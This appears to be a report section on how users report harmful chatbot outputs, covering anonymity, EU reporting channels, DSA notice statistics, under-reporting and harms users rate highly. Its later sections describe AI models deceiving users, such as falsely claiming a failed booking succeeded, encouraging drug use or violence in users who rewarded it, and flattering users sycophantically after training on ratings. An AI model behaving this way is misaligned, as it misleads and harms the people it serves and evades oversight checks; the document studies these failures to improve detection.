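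Whether confidentiality can replace anonymity also depends on whom the reporter fears. Confidentiality would not reassure the malware writer much, because he fears that the recipient might pass his name to the police. The student fears his flatmate, so confidentiality would protect him almost as well as anonymity if he trusted the recipient. Neither would help if the student was the only person who could have seen the screen, because the flatmate could guess who had reported it.

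A user who wants to report a jailbreak anonymously has to leave out the session identifier, because it leads to his account as well as to the conversation in the developer's logs. He can describe the prompt instead, and the developer can then try it. That works for a reliable jailbreak, but not for a dangerous answer that the model gave only once.

Even if anonymity removes the fear of reporting, it will lead to more reports of serious harm only if that fear was what held people back. It doesn't help people who don't know which reporting channels exist, and many AI researchers don't.

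Opponents of anonymous reporting can point to three drawbacks. The recipient cannot ask follow-up questions, which matters because reports often omit the model's version or how the user accessed it. Abuse is easier, since one person with a grudge can send the same accusation fifty times and appear to be fifty people. The recipient also knows nothing about the sender that would help it judge whether to believe the report.

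The last drawback is probably smaller for AI misuse than for most kinds of wrongdoing. An investigator who receives an anonymous report that a manager has bullied someone depends on witnesses, but a provider that receives an anonymous report that an account holder is growing a pathogen can look at the account's conversations, if it still has them. The report has to identify the account, though, so one about "my flatmate" needs to include a name or e-mail address.

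Company ethics hotlines are a good source of data on anonymous and named reports, because many accept both and employers can record how many of each kind an investigation substantiates. Those rates are easy to misread. Suppose a hotline receives 100 named reports and substantiates 50. It then starts accepting anonymous reports, receives 60 and substantiates 20. The company has learned of 20 more real cases, but its overall rate has fallen from 50% to about 44%, which could be mistaken for a decline in quality. Some of the other 40 anonymous reports may also be true, but investigators could not question whoever made them.

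Even a reliable company hotline figure might not apply to chatbots, because employees know their colleagues and their company's rules, while an end user may know only what appeared on a screen. For AI channels, the survey by Longpre and colleagues records which forms allow anonymity, but not how many reports came through them or how many proved true. The claim that anonymity brings in more reports of serious AI misuse is therefore plausible, but it rests on reasoning about motives rather than measurement.

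### The AI Office's anonymous inbox

A two-way anonymous mailbox lets staff follow up on some anonymous reports. The reporter sends a report through a secure website, without giving a name or e-mail address, and later returns to an inbox there to answer questions from staff. If the reporter never comes back, the questions go unanswered.

The EU's AI Office launched a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can submit reports and documents in any EU language, follow their report's progress, and answer questions while remaining anonymous. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven days and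 to report back on the investigation within three months by default and six at most. AIWI, which advised on the drafting of the policies, praised the design but could not verify the protections in practice.

The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees, contractors, shareholders and board members, so ordinary users cannot use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). People outside the EU may use it too, but AIWI notes that they lack the EU's legal protection against retaliation. For reports of breaches of the AI Act itself, that protection was due to start only in August 2026.

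The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is open to any individual or organisation, but complainants must identify themselves and give contact details. The AI Office treats complaints confidentially and passes them to national authorities only with the complainant's consent. Companies that build products on another provider's model have a separate route.

| Commission channel | Who may use it | Can the reporter stay anonymous? | Does it cover the duties of general-purpose model providers? |
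|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Yes |
| Complaints tool | Anyone | No | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build on another provider's model | No | Yes |

The last column matters most for catastrophic misuse. The complaints tool excludes Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which set out the duties of general-purpose model providers, including those on systemic risk and serious incidents. An end user who thinks a provider has ignored a biological threat therefore cannot complain to the AI Office anonymously, and cannot use its public form to complain about those duties under their own name.

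It is not entirely clear who counts as professionally connected. The Commission's page on the whistleblower tool mentions people connected to providers, while its page on complaints also mentions those connected to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. If deployers are included, a nurse could report a problem with her hospital's chatbot anonymously, but a patient using the same chatbot could not.

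The technology isn't limited to insiders, so a provider could give its users the same kind of inbox. The AI Office may restrict its inbox to insiders because three people could hardly read reports from every ChatGPT user in the EU.

### Evidence that is illegal to hold

Some reporters cannot safely attach their evidence, whether or not they give their name. Submitting a copy of child sexual abuse material as evidence may be as illegal as possessing it, even when the sender means to help. Longpre and colleagues point out that image and video generators are particularly prone to producing such material. Few reporting forms give guidance about it, though Google's vulnerability programme sends researchers to the company's separate form for reporting illegal content.

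A reporter can avoid copying the material by telling the recipient where it is. A DSA notice must give the item's exact location but need not include the item itself, and for this kind of material the reporter need not give a name. For a picture on a public website, a web address is enough.

An image that a chatbot produces in a private conversation has no public web address to report. The user can flag it inside the product, which is safer than taking a screenshot because the provider already has the image, so nobody has to make another copy. But the flag comes from the account that requested the image. If an innocent request produced an illegal image, the user has to trust the provider to read the conversation and see that the request was innocent. A user who doesn't may delete the conversation and tell nobody.

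## Under-reporting: how few harms become reports

When a user deletes a frightening conversation and tells nobody, the provider has nothing to investigate. The capture rate is the share of harmful events that users report. If a chatbot gives 1,000 dangerous answers in a month and users report 50 of them, the capture rate is 5%.

A harmful answer becomes a report only if someone gets through four stages:

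1. They see the harm.
2. They judge it worth reporting.
3. They find a channel.
4. They finish the report.

Each stage's pass rate is the share of cases reaching that stage that get through it, and the capture rate is the four pass rates multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that users recognize the harm in half of the 1,000 dangerous answers and think 40% of those are worth reporting. Half of the users who want to report find a channel, and half of those finish the report. That leaves 500 answers after the first stage, then 200, 100 and 50, for a capture rate of 5%. The table shows how this hypothetical rate changes when a provider makes improvements.

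| Improvement | Calculation | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 5% |
| Everyone who starts a report finishes it | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 | 10% |
| Everyone who wants to report finds the channel and finishes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 1 | 20% |
| Every pass rate rises by ten percentage points | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 10.8% |

A flawless form would double the reporting rate, but only to 10%. If everyone could also find the form, the rate would still be only 20%, because for 800 of the 1,000 answers nobody got as far as looking for one. The stages can also affect one another. A more prominent button may attract people with weaker reasons to report, who may be more likely to give up halfway.

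A provider could measure its capture rate by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations, count the harmful answers and check how many of them users had reported. Social media platforms in the EU already have to publish a similar figure for their automated filters, called recall, which is the share of rule-breaking items that a filter catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists the figures for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a recall of 52%, while YouTube reported 0.15% for users' content, which is so low that the two companies probably measured different things. Outsiders rarely get to sample private chats, so much of the evidence on user reports comes from asking people what they do on social media.

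### Who reports, and why others don't

In July 2025 the Berlin non-profit Das NETTZ, with researchers from universities in Mainz and Munich, surveyed 2,040 German-speaking social media users aged 18 to 69. According to Das NETTZ's *Between Click and Consequence*, 45% had reported problematic content at least once.

That figure, like others from surveys of this kind, shows how many people have ever got through all four stages. The capture rate, or share of harms reported, could be far lower. Suppose 100 users each see 50 harmful posts in a year, and 45 of them report one post each. In a survey, 45% of these users would say they had reported something, but they would have reported only 45 of 5,000 harmful posts, or 0.9%.

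People report much more when they are the target. Das NETTZ cites a 2024 German survey in which 34% of all respondents had reported online hate directly to a platform, compared with 74% of those personally affected by it. In another 2024 study, by the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation, 54% of 890 people who had been insulted online had reported the posts to the platform or a government agency. The two figures for victims differ by 20 points, so the wording and the choice of respondents matter, but both are well above the figure for users in general.

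Both the Bavarian institute and Das NETTZ also asked why people had not reported. The questions differed, so only the rough order is comparable.

| Reason | Das NETTZ, problematic content | Bavarian institute, insults |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting is pointless | 36% | 57% |
| No personal interest in doing so | 32% | 66% |
| Did not find or know of a channel | 26% | 44% |
| Unsure about the law or the consequences | 18% | 35% |
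| Lack of time | 19% | Not given |

The two most common reasons arise at the second stage, when people decide whether a report is worth the trouble. Better menus would not help someone who expects the platform to ignore the report. A 26-year-old told Das NETTZ that TikTok had promised to review a post and then done nothing. "Why should I bother?" she said. Users of AI products may have similar grounds for doubt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, says in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that it sent 20 reports through OpenAI's web form in September 2025 and received one reply in two weeks.

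Lack of confidence seems to be a smaller obstacle. About three quarters of the people in the Das NETTZ survey felt confident they could report content, and 57% said they knew and understood the reporting options, yet fewer than half had ever used them. Younger and better-educated people were more likely to have reported something. If the same holds for chatbots, providers will receive fewer reports of harms that mainly affect older or less educated users.

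People are probably more likely to report severe harms. The 20 users whom Das NETTZ interviewed in depth named suicide announcements and child abuse as top priorities for reporting, while their willingness to report an insult often depended on whether it was aimed at them or someone they knew. A single capture rate for all harms would therefore probably be too low for grave harms that people recognise and too high for minor ones. However, these are stated intentions, and neither survey observed whether people acted on them.

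### How the forms lose people

Social media users in the EU can report a post under the platform's own rules or send a legal notice under Article 16, and several researchers have found the legal route harder to use.

In *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user*, Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025) report on 12 interviews about reporting with professionals, including regulators from three EU countries, lawyers, and staff of organisations that report content on users' behalf. Participants commented as they went through Facebook's and TikTok's reporting screens from May 2024, shown on a digital whiteboard with the text of each step.

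The participants saw reporting as a side task for people who had opened the app to scroll, and named several things that would put users off. A person might face up to seven screens. Phrases such as "punishable under law" could frighten people who were unsure they were right, and being asked for a name and e-mail address in a notice could deter those who wanted to stay anonymous. One participant called it "wildly ambitious" to expect users to know the law. None of the participants, including the regulators, had known that Facebook showed different legal reporting screens in different EU countries.

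One user representative disagreed and did not think that platforms expected much legal knowledge from users. Sekwenz and her co-authors did not interview ordinary users. The participants spoke for them, and people who help with complaints for a living mostly meet users who have run into trouble. The interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong with a form, but not of how often it does.

Das NETTZ measured that with replicas of the reporting tools of Meta (Facebook and Instagram), TikTok and X. It randomly assigned each of its 2,040 respondents to one platform, showed them insults, threats or racist comments that courts had ruled criminal, and asked them to report what they saw. They could stop at any time.

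| Replica | Chose a fitting category | Took the legal route | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| TikTok | 75% | 2% | 6% |
| X | 82% | 11% | 9% |

Although every item was illegal, few people took the legal route. Interviewees said they had picked the first category that seemed to fit, such as hate speech, and never reached the "illegal content" option. Among those who took the legal route, 27% gave up, compared with 4% of those who reported a breach of the platform's rules. Of the 117 people who gave up on either route, about a third no longer knew how to continue and about a quarter felt overwhelmed by the options.

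The 27% figure is uncertain. Das NETTZ assigned people to platforms at random but let them choose their own reporting route, so those who took the legal one may have differed from the rest. The percentages imply that only about 150 people took it, of whom about 40 gave up. The true dropout rate may be higher, because the replicas did not ask for a real name and several interviewees disliked being asked for one. Some interviewees found the legal form easier than they had expected, and some thought its detailed questions made the platform more likely to take them seriously.

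X's replica shows how improving one stage of reporting can lead to losses at the next. X asks users at the start whether they are reporting illegal content or a breach of its rules. This made the legal route easier to find, and more people took it than on the other platforms, but X also had the highest share of people who gave up. Das NETTZ did not ask people why they rated X's process more critically than the others, but suggests that low trust in X may play a part.

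Schmid, Böswald and Jost (2026) also find in *Too Difficult to Report?* that the legal route leads to more abandoned reports, more wrong categories and more difficulty. This is probably not independent confirmation, because all three also worked on the Das NETTZ study and the numbers of interviews and survey respondents are identical. Their article adds that people who felt more capable of reporting had less trouble with the process.

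Regulators have concentrated on these later stages. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 because it suspected the company's reporting tools were not easy to access or user-friendly. Meta's commitments, which the Commission has since made binding, mainly reduce the number of clicks needed to report. This should help people who already want to report, but it will matter less to the third or more of non-reporters who think reporting is pointless, unless Meta also responds better to reports.

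A safety flag in ChatGPT or Claude asks for little more than a category and perhaps a comment, so losses at the last stage may be closer to the 4% for ordinary reports. But the flag is behind the thumbs-down button, where some of the people Frik and colleagues tested did not look for it, so more users may drop out while looking for it. OpenAI's form for illegal content is more like the legal route.

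### What notice counts can reveal

The DSA also requires companies to publish figures on the notices they receive and the content they restrict. Trujillo and colleagues compared the figures in platforms' transparency reports with those in an EU database, to which platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision. The comparison covered the eight largest social media platforms in the EU in the second half of 2025.

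The transparency reports list about 1.15 million actions that followed Article 16 notices. The same platforms reported roughly 794 million actions taken on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, or nearly 700 for every action that began with a notice. This ratio does not show that users contribute almost nothing, because the figures count only actions and so leave out notices that platforms rejected. The campaign group HateAid also argues that reports under platform rules are unlikely to appear in the DSA's notice figures, so some own-initiative actions may have begun with an ordinary user report.

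The two sets should agree, and for several platforms they are far apart:

| Platform | Actions after Article 16 notices, transparency report | Same actions, EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| X | 388,095 | None |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 |
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 |

Two official sources give figures for how many notices led Snapchat to act, and one figure is almost 600 times larger than the other. Snapchat is an established service of the kind the DSA was written for. AI providers are newer to this reporting, and their products fit the law less well.

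The obvious measure of reporting for ChatGPT is notices per million EU users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company counts notices and gives the totals in accompanying spreadsheets. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI put the average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature at 120.4 million for the six months to 30 September 2025. With that many users, every 1,000 notices in the year would come to about eight per million users. With the 185.6 million that OpenAI gave a year later, they would come to about five, so the rate would fall by about a third even if users reported as many harms as before.

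Dividing the number of notices by the number of users also mixes different services. The notices cover ChatGPT as a whole, its custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, while the user figure covers only search. People who use ChatGPT without searching can send notices but aren't in the user count, which makes the rate look higher than it is.

The notice count excludes thumbs-down ratings, and it is unclear whether it includes safety flags. OpenAI's letter defines notices as submissions under Article 16, but describes the figures as covering "external notices and user reports" that allege violations. The company's report for 2024 mentioned both the web form and the options inside ChatGPT for flagging items that may be illegal or break its terms, but didn't give separate numbers for each (OpenAI). If the notice figures exclude flags, they miss the reporting route that most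 users would see first, and if they include flags, they can't be compared with figures from a company that counts only submissions through the legal form.

The categories also need careful reading, because OpenAI sorts notices by what the reporter alleged. If a user reports a conversation as violence but reviewers decide the problem is fraud, OpenAI acts on it as fraud, but the notice stays under violence in the table. Reports that OpenAI closes after finding no breach of the law or of its terms still count as notices. The totals are therefore a better measure of what worried people enough to report than of what was actually wrong.

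Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers even less: only May to December 2025, and only the parts of Claude.ai that Anthropic considers within the DSA's scope. The company also notes that the EU's templates do not always suit a service like Claude. Differences between ChatGPT and Claude in notices per million users would largely reflect how each company interprets the DSA.

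Some of this should improve once the DSA's strictest requirements apply to ChatGPT, because services in that tier must publish user numbers for each EU country. Those numbers can be unreliable, though. Trujillo and colleagues point out that YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Even complete data on notices would not be enough to calculate the capture rate, the share of harmful answers that users report. Suppose one chatbot gives 100 harmful answers per million users and its users report 10% of them, while another gives 1,000 and its users report 1%. Both providers receive 10 notices per million users, although the second chatbot gives ten times as many harmful answers. Calculating the capture rate also requires a count of the unreported harmful answers.

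### Complaints on Reddit

Some people who never file a report still describe the problem in public. For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. From 51 forums, 31 of them devoted to AI, they kept 4,438 top-ranking posts and 48,797 comments on those posts. They then used a language model to identify the risks people described and sort them into the seven categories that the US standards agency NIST uses for trustworthy AI.

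On average across the chatbots, 61.3% of the reported risks concerned the system's validity and reliability, including made-up facts and inconsistent answers. Safety, meaning danger to life, health, property or the environment, accounted for 6.39% of all reported risks, or about 2,000 of some 32,000 mentions. ChatGPT users raised safety more often than the overall pattern would predict.

The safety figure is too uncertain to justify two decimal places. Li and colleagues checked the language model against 200 entries that people had labelled, and it chose the right category 87% of the time. An error rate of 13% across 32,000 mentions would put about 4,200 in the wrong category, twice as many as the whole safety group. The sample also favours popular posts and people who enjoy discussing AI. Complaints about unreliable answers almost certainly far outnumber complaints about danger, but the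 true share for safety could be several points higher or lower.

The individual complaints are more informative than the percentages. One user wrote that ChatGPT had suggested switching off a browser security protection across an entire website without mentioning that this would be a serious security flaw. Another complained that ChatGPT helped people justify harmful behaviour and blame everyone else. A third said a change to a chatbot was like watching a friend "being slowly lobotomized". The first complaint would make a useful flaw report if the user included the prompt. The other two would fit awkwardly under "Safety or Legal concern", because nothing illegal happened and no single answer may have been at fault.

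Nobody knows how many of these people also pressed thumbs-down or wrote to the provider, so a capture rate can't be calculated from this study either. It does show that some users notice a problem and write about it at length where the provider won't see it without looking. The forum monitoring that the Code of Practice suggests could pick up such posts. Unlike a safety flag, a post doesn't come with the full conversation attached, but other users can reply that the same thing happened to them.

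### One reader instead of thousands

Almost all the figures on reporting behaviour above come from social media, where a harmful post may have thousands of readers. A chatbot's answer usually has one. The difference matters a great deal, and a short calculation shows why. If each reader has a probability p of reporting a post, and readers act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* readers reports it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per reader, the results are:

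- 1 reader: 5%
- 14 readers: 51%
- 100 readers: 99%

A platform can learn about most harmful posts that are widely seen, even if very few readers report them. When only one person sees an AI model's answer, the provider gets no report unless that person sends one.

Real readers do not decide independently whether to report a post. Some may assume somebody else has already reported it, and the members of an extremist group may all approve of it, so a thousand readers may produce no reports. The calculation therefore exaggerates the advantage of a large audience, but some advantage surely remains for posts that reach people outside a closed group.

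Some social media research is still useful for understanding how chatbot users report harm. The surveys and the Das NETTZ experiment describe what one person does when faced with harmful content, and a chatbot user also decides individually whether to report it. The share of harmful posts that at least one person reports does not apply to chatbots, because it depends on the size of the audience.

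A chatbot user's situation differs from that of someone reporting a stranger's post, in ways that could make reporting either more or less likely. Chatbot users are often the ones harmed, and people report more when they are the target. They don't have to accuse another person, who might retaliate, and the software attaches the conversation for them. But the report also exposes their own side of that conversation, whereas reporting a stranger's post reveals little about the person reporting it. Chatbot users can also easily get rid of a bad answer without reporting it, by asking again or closing the window. This is much like hiding a post, which several of the experts whom Sekwenz and her co-authors interviewed saw as a reasonable alternative to reporting it.

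A harmful output is more likely to be reported if the model repeats it to many users, just as a public post is more likely to be reported if many people read it. If a model gives the same wrong painkiller dose to 1,000 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the provider can expect about 50 reports and is almost certain to receive at least one. If the model gives that answer only once, the chance of a report is 5%. Repetition helps only if the provider recognises that the 50 reports describe one flaw, which is harder when each user phrased the question differently and got a slightly different answer.

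The people harmed by an AI output may also never have used the chatbot. When someone posts a fake intimate image made with AI, the woman in the picture and everyone who sees it can report it, but they will naturally report it to the social network where they found it. The network may remove the image without telling the company whose model made it, and may not know which company that was. The harm then appears in the network's figures but not in the provider's.

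## Harms that users do not notice or rate as good

Unlike the woman in the fake picture, many people harmed by an AI answer do not know it. Surveys of non-reporters cannot find them, and the reasons that Das NETTZ and the Bavarian institute collected came from people who had already recognised the harm. A shorter form or a faster reply may persuade someone who saw a harm and kept quiet to report it. Neither will bring in a report from someone who liked the answer, so the capture rate for harms that nobody recognises is zero.

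### Four kinds of harm by visibility

| What the user sees | Example | Likely rating | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm, at once | The chatbot insults the user | Thumbs-down | The user, in the conversation |
| The harm, later | Bad medical advice | None, or a thumbs-up at first | The user or a doctor, perhaps weeks afterwards |
| Perhaps never the harm | A subtle error, or flattery that feeds a delusion | None, or a thumbs-up | Relatives, experts or the provider's own reviewers |
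| The help they asked for | Instructions for a fraud | Thumbs-up | The victim or a bystander |

The report buttons under an answer are best suited to insults, because the user is annoyed, can see the evidence on the screen, and only has to decide whether reporting seems worth the trouble.

Harm from bad medical advice is hard to report because by the time a symptom such as a rash appears, the user may have closed or deleted the conversation or forgotten which chatbot gave the advice. The user may even have given the answer a thumbs-up before the symptom appeared. A channel for such harms has to exist outside the chat window and accept reports without a link to the conversation. The provider also has to keep conversations long enough to check late reports.

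A person is poorly placed to report a chatbot that is reinforcing their delusion. A relative may notice, but cannot flag a response in that person's account and may know little more than that the person talks to ChatGPT all night. Providers therefore need a reporting form for third parties, and they also need to search for these harms themselves.

A user who wants help with a fraud has reason to complain only if the model refuses, and his thumbs-down would then mark a correct refusal as a bad response. In most catastrophic misuse, too, the user wants the harmful output and so has no reason to report it.

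People may notice the same harmful answer at different times, or not at all. A pharmacist sees a wrong dose at once, a patient may find out in hospital, and a patient who recovers may never connect the illness to the answer.

### What happens when a model learns from ratings

Providers can also train models on user ratings, so a good rating for a harmful answer can hide the harm and also teach the model to repeat it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had other language models play the users and rate answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, then retrained that model on the ratings over several rounds.

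In one task, a simulated user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A real traveller would discover the false claim at the airport, long after rating the conversation.

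In an experiment with simulated users, a chatbot doing a therapy-like task learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. This happened even when only 2% of users rewarded this, and the chatbot still gave the others proper advice, so it would look safe in most random checks. The researchers chose how these users would react, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would reward such responses.

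### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model very sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

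OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes to memory, fresher data and the use of feedback, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

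*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) puts more of the blame on ratings. This New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the company's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI comes close to the same explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

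OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing measures that included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. User ratings had also helped train the model, so any flattery that raised scores in training would probably raise them in the test as well.

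Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand told OpenAI that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI relied on good user scores despite a warning from its staff, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

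Users complained publicly almost as soon as everyone had the update. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model had been the default for roughly four days in a product that 500 million people used each week.

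User complaints helped reveal this harm, which user ratings had helped cause. Each rating only contributed to an average, and most users in the A/B test were content. A complaint about the soggy cereal café included the question, the answer and the reason the answer was absurd, so OpenAI could learn more from a few complaints than from a favourable average. It is less clear whether a reporting channel helped, because OpenAI mentions user feedback among the signals it monitored without separating flags in ChatGPT from posts on social media.

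Users also complained only about the flattery they found ridiculous. In March, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received a wave of e-mails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. The senders wrote these e-mails as praise, but they were reports of a harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the messages put the new behaviour "on our radar".

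The version that OpenAI restored in April dated from that same period, and Altman publicly counted it among the sycophantic ones. It remained the default, and its quieter flattery lasted for months, although four days of cruder flattery had caused an outcry. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including a recruiter in Toronto who came to believe he had discovered a formula that would break the internet. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters do not attribute every case to one version of the model.

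### How Claude users rated conversations that may have misled them

Anthropic has measured how often its own chatbot might weaken people's judgement and how those people rated the experience. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment":

- reality distortion, when the user comes to hold false beliefs
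- value judgement distortion, when the user adopts moral judgements that are not really their own
- action distortion, when the user acts against their own values

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. A transcript is rarely enough to tell what someone truly values, so the main figures cover potential harm. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that relatives were spying on him, or write a break-up message for someone to send word for word. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

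| Distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred | Thumbs-up rate when it seemed to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% of conversations | Above average |
| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Below average |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% of conversations | Below average |

The last column comes from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, which is why it has an entry for value judgements. In that sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more thumbs-ups than the average conversation. Ratings fell below average only when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or judgements. When users seemed to have acted on false beliefs, ratings stayed high, and most of these users still held the belief.

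This matches the difference between harms that people notice later and harms they may never notice. The match partly comes from the method, because the researchers often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The finding about false beliefs is not circular in this way. It also matters more for reporting, because a user who has just sent a confrontational message to an imagined conspirator may be grateful for the help.

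Even at these low rates, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for reality distortion. Their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret an action often don't return to the chat to mention it. The ratings are also uncertain, because users choose whether to rate, each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer. The screening step also dropped conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the study doesn't show how people rate help with wrongdoing.

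Another test in the paper weakens the case that ratings must make models worse. The researchers used a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer, to choose among 32 answers that Claude had written to the same prompt. This did not noticeably change the share of disempowering answers. Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. Some forms of training on human preferences evidently do less damage than OpenAI's did in April 2025.

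### Why people prefer the flattering answer

Unlike the Claude ratings, experiments can compare how people respond to a flattering answer and a frank one about the same problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports such experiments. The researchers first gave 11 leading models 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of personal conflicts and statements about harmful acts. The models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of conflicts came from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is in the wrong. The researchers used only cases in which voters had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

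The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either validated or challenged them. Those it validated felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts.

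Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Stanford (2026), the models rarely wrote that the user was "right" and expressed their approval in neutral, academic language. When a user admitted he had pretended to be unemployed for two years, a model told him that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand his relationship. Many people would take that answer for balanced advice, though they would easily recognise an insult.

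Shaoshuai Meng, of Peking University, raised questions about the study's method in a letter to *Science* and called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and her co-authors accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as anything from adviser to editor. That affects the 49% figure more than the experiments, which compared two chatbots with each other. The experiments are weaker in another way, because they compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral answer, so some participants may simply have disliked criticism.

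Some users do notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Users there detected flattery by pitching deliberately weak business ideas or by putting the same question to a rival product. They then rewrote their instructions, ignored the compliments, switched to another chatbot or stopped using it for personal matters. The paper does not mention users reporting the problem to OpenAI. Users welcomed the flattery in 10% of discussions and objected to it in 9.5%, and some credited it with helping them through a crisis. These figures are keyword counts from people who chose to write about the subject, so they don't show how many users detect flattery.

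Researchers can reveal harms that users do not report. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Advice Due to Excessive Flattery, Study Finds*, logs the *Science* study itself as an AI incident.

### Can a rating still warn of harm?

The case against using ratings to detect harm is that a rating records how satisfied someone was at the time. People are often satisfied when they can't see a harm or wanted it, so a high rating doesn't show that an answer was safe. A low rating usually means that the answer was wrong, dull or unwelcome rather than harmful.

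This argument is convincing for a bare vote, but less so when the user gives a reason. A comment such as "It agreed with me even after I said I was guessing" describes a fault that staff can look for in other conversations. OpenAI also has a point when it writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". But only people who noticed a fault can explain it, so stated reasons will mostly describe insults, plain errors and advice that users have come to regret.

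Changes in ratings can also be informative, but their direction may be misleading. In April 2025, a worse model received good scores. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. A provider that treated every fall in ratings as a fault would have undone this improvement. Providers have as much reason to investigate an unexplained rise as a fall.

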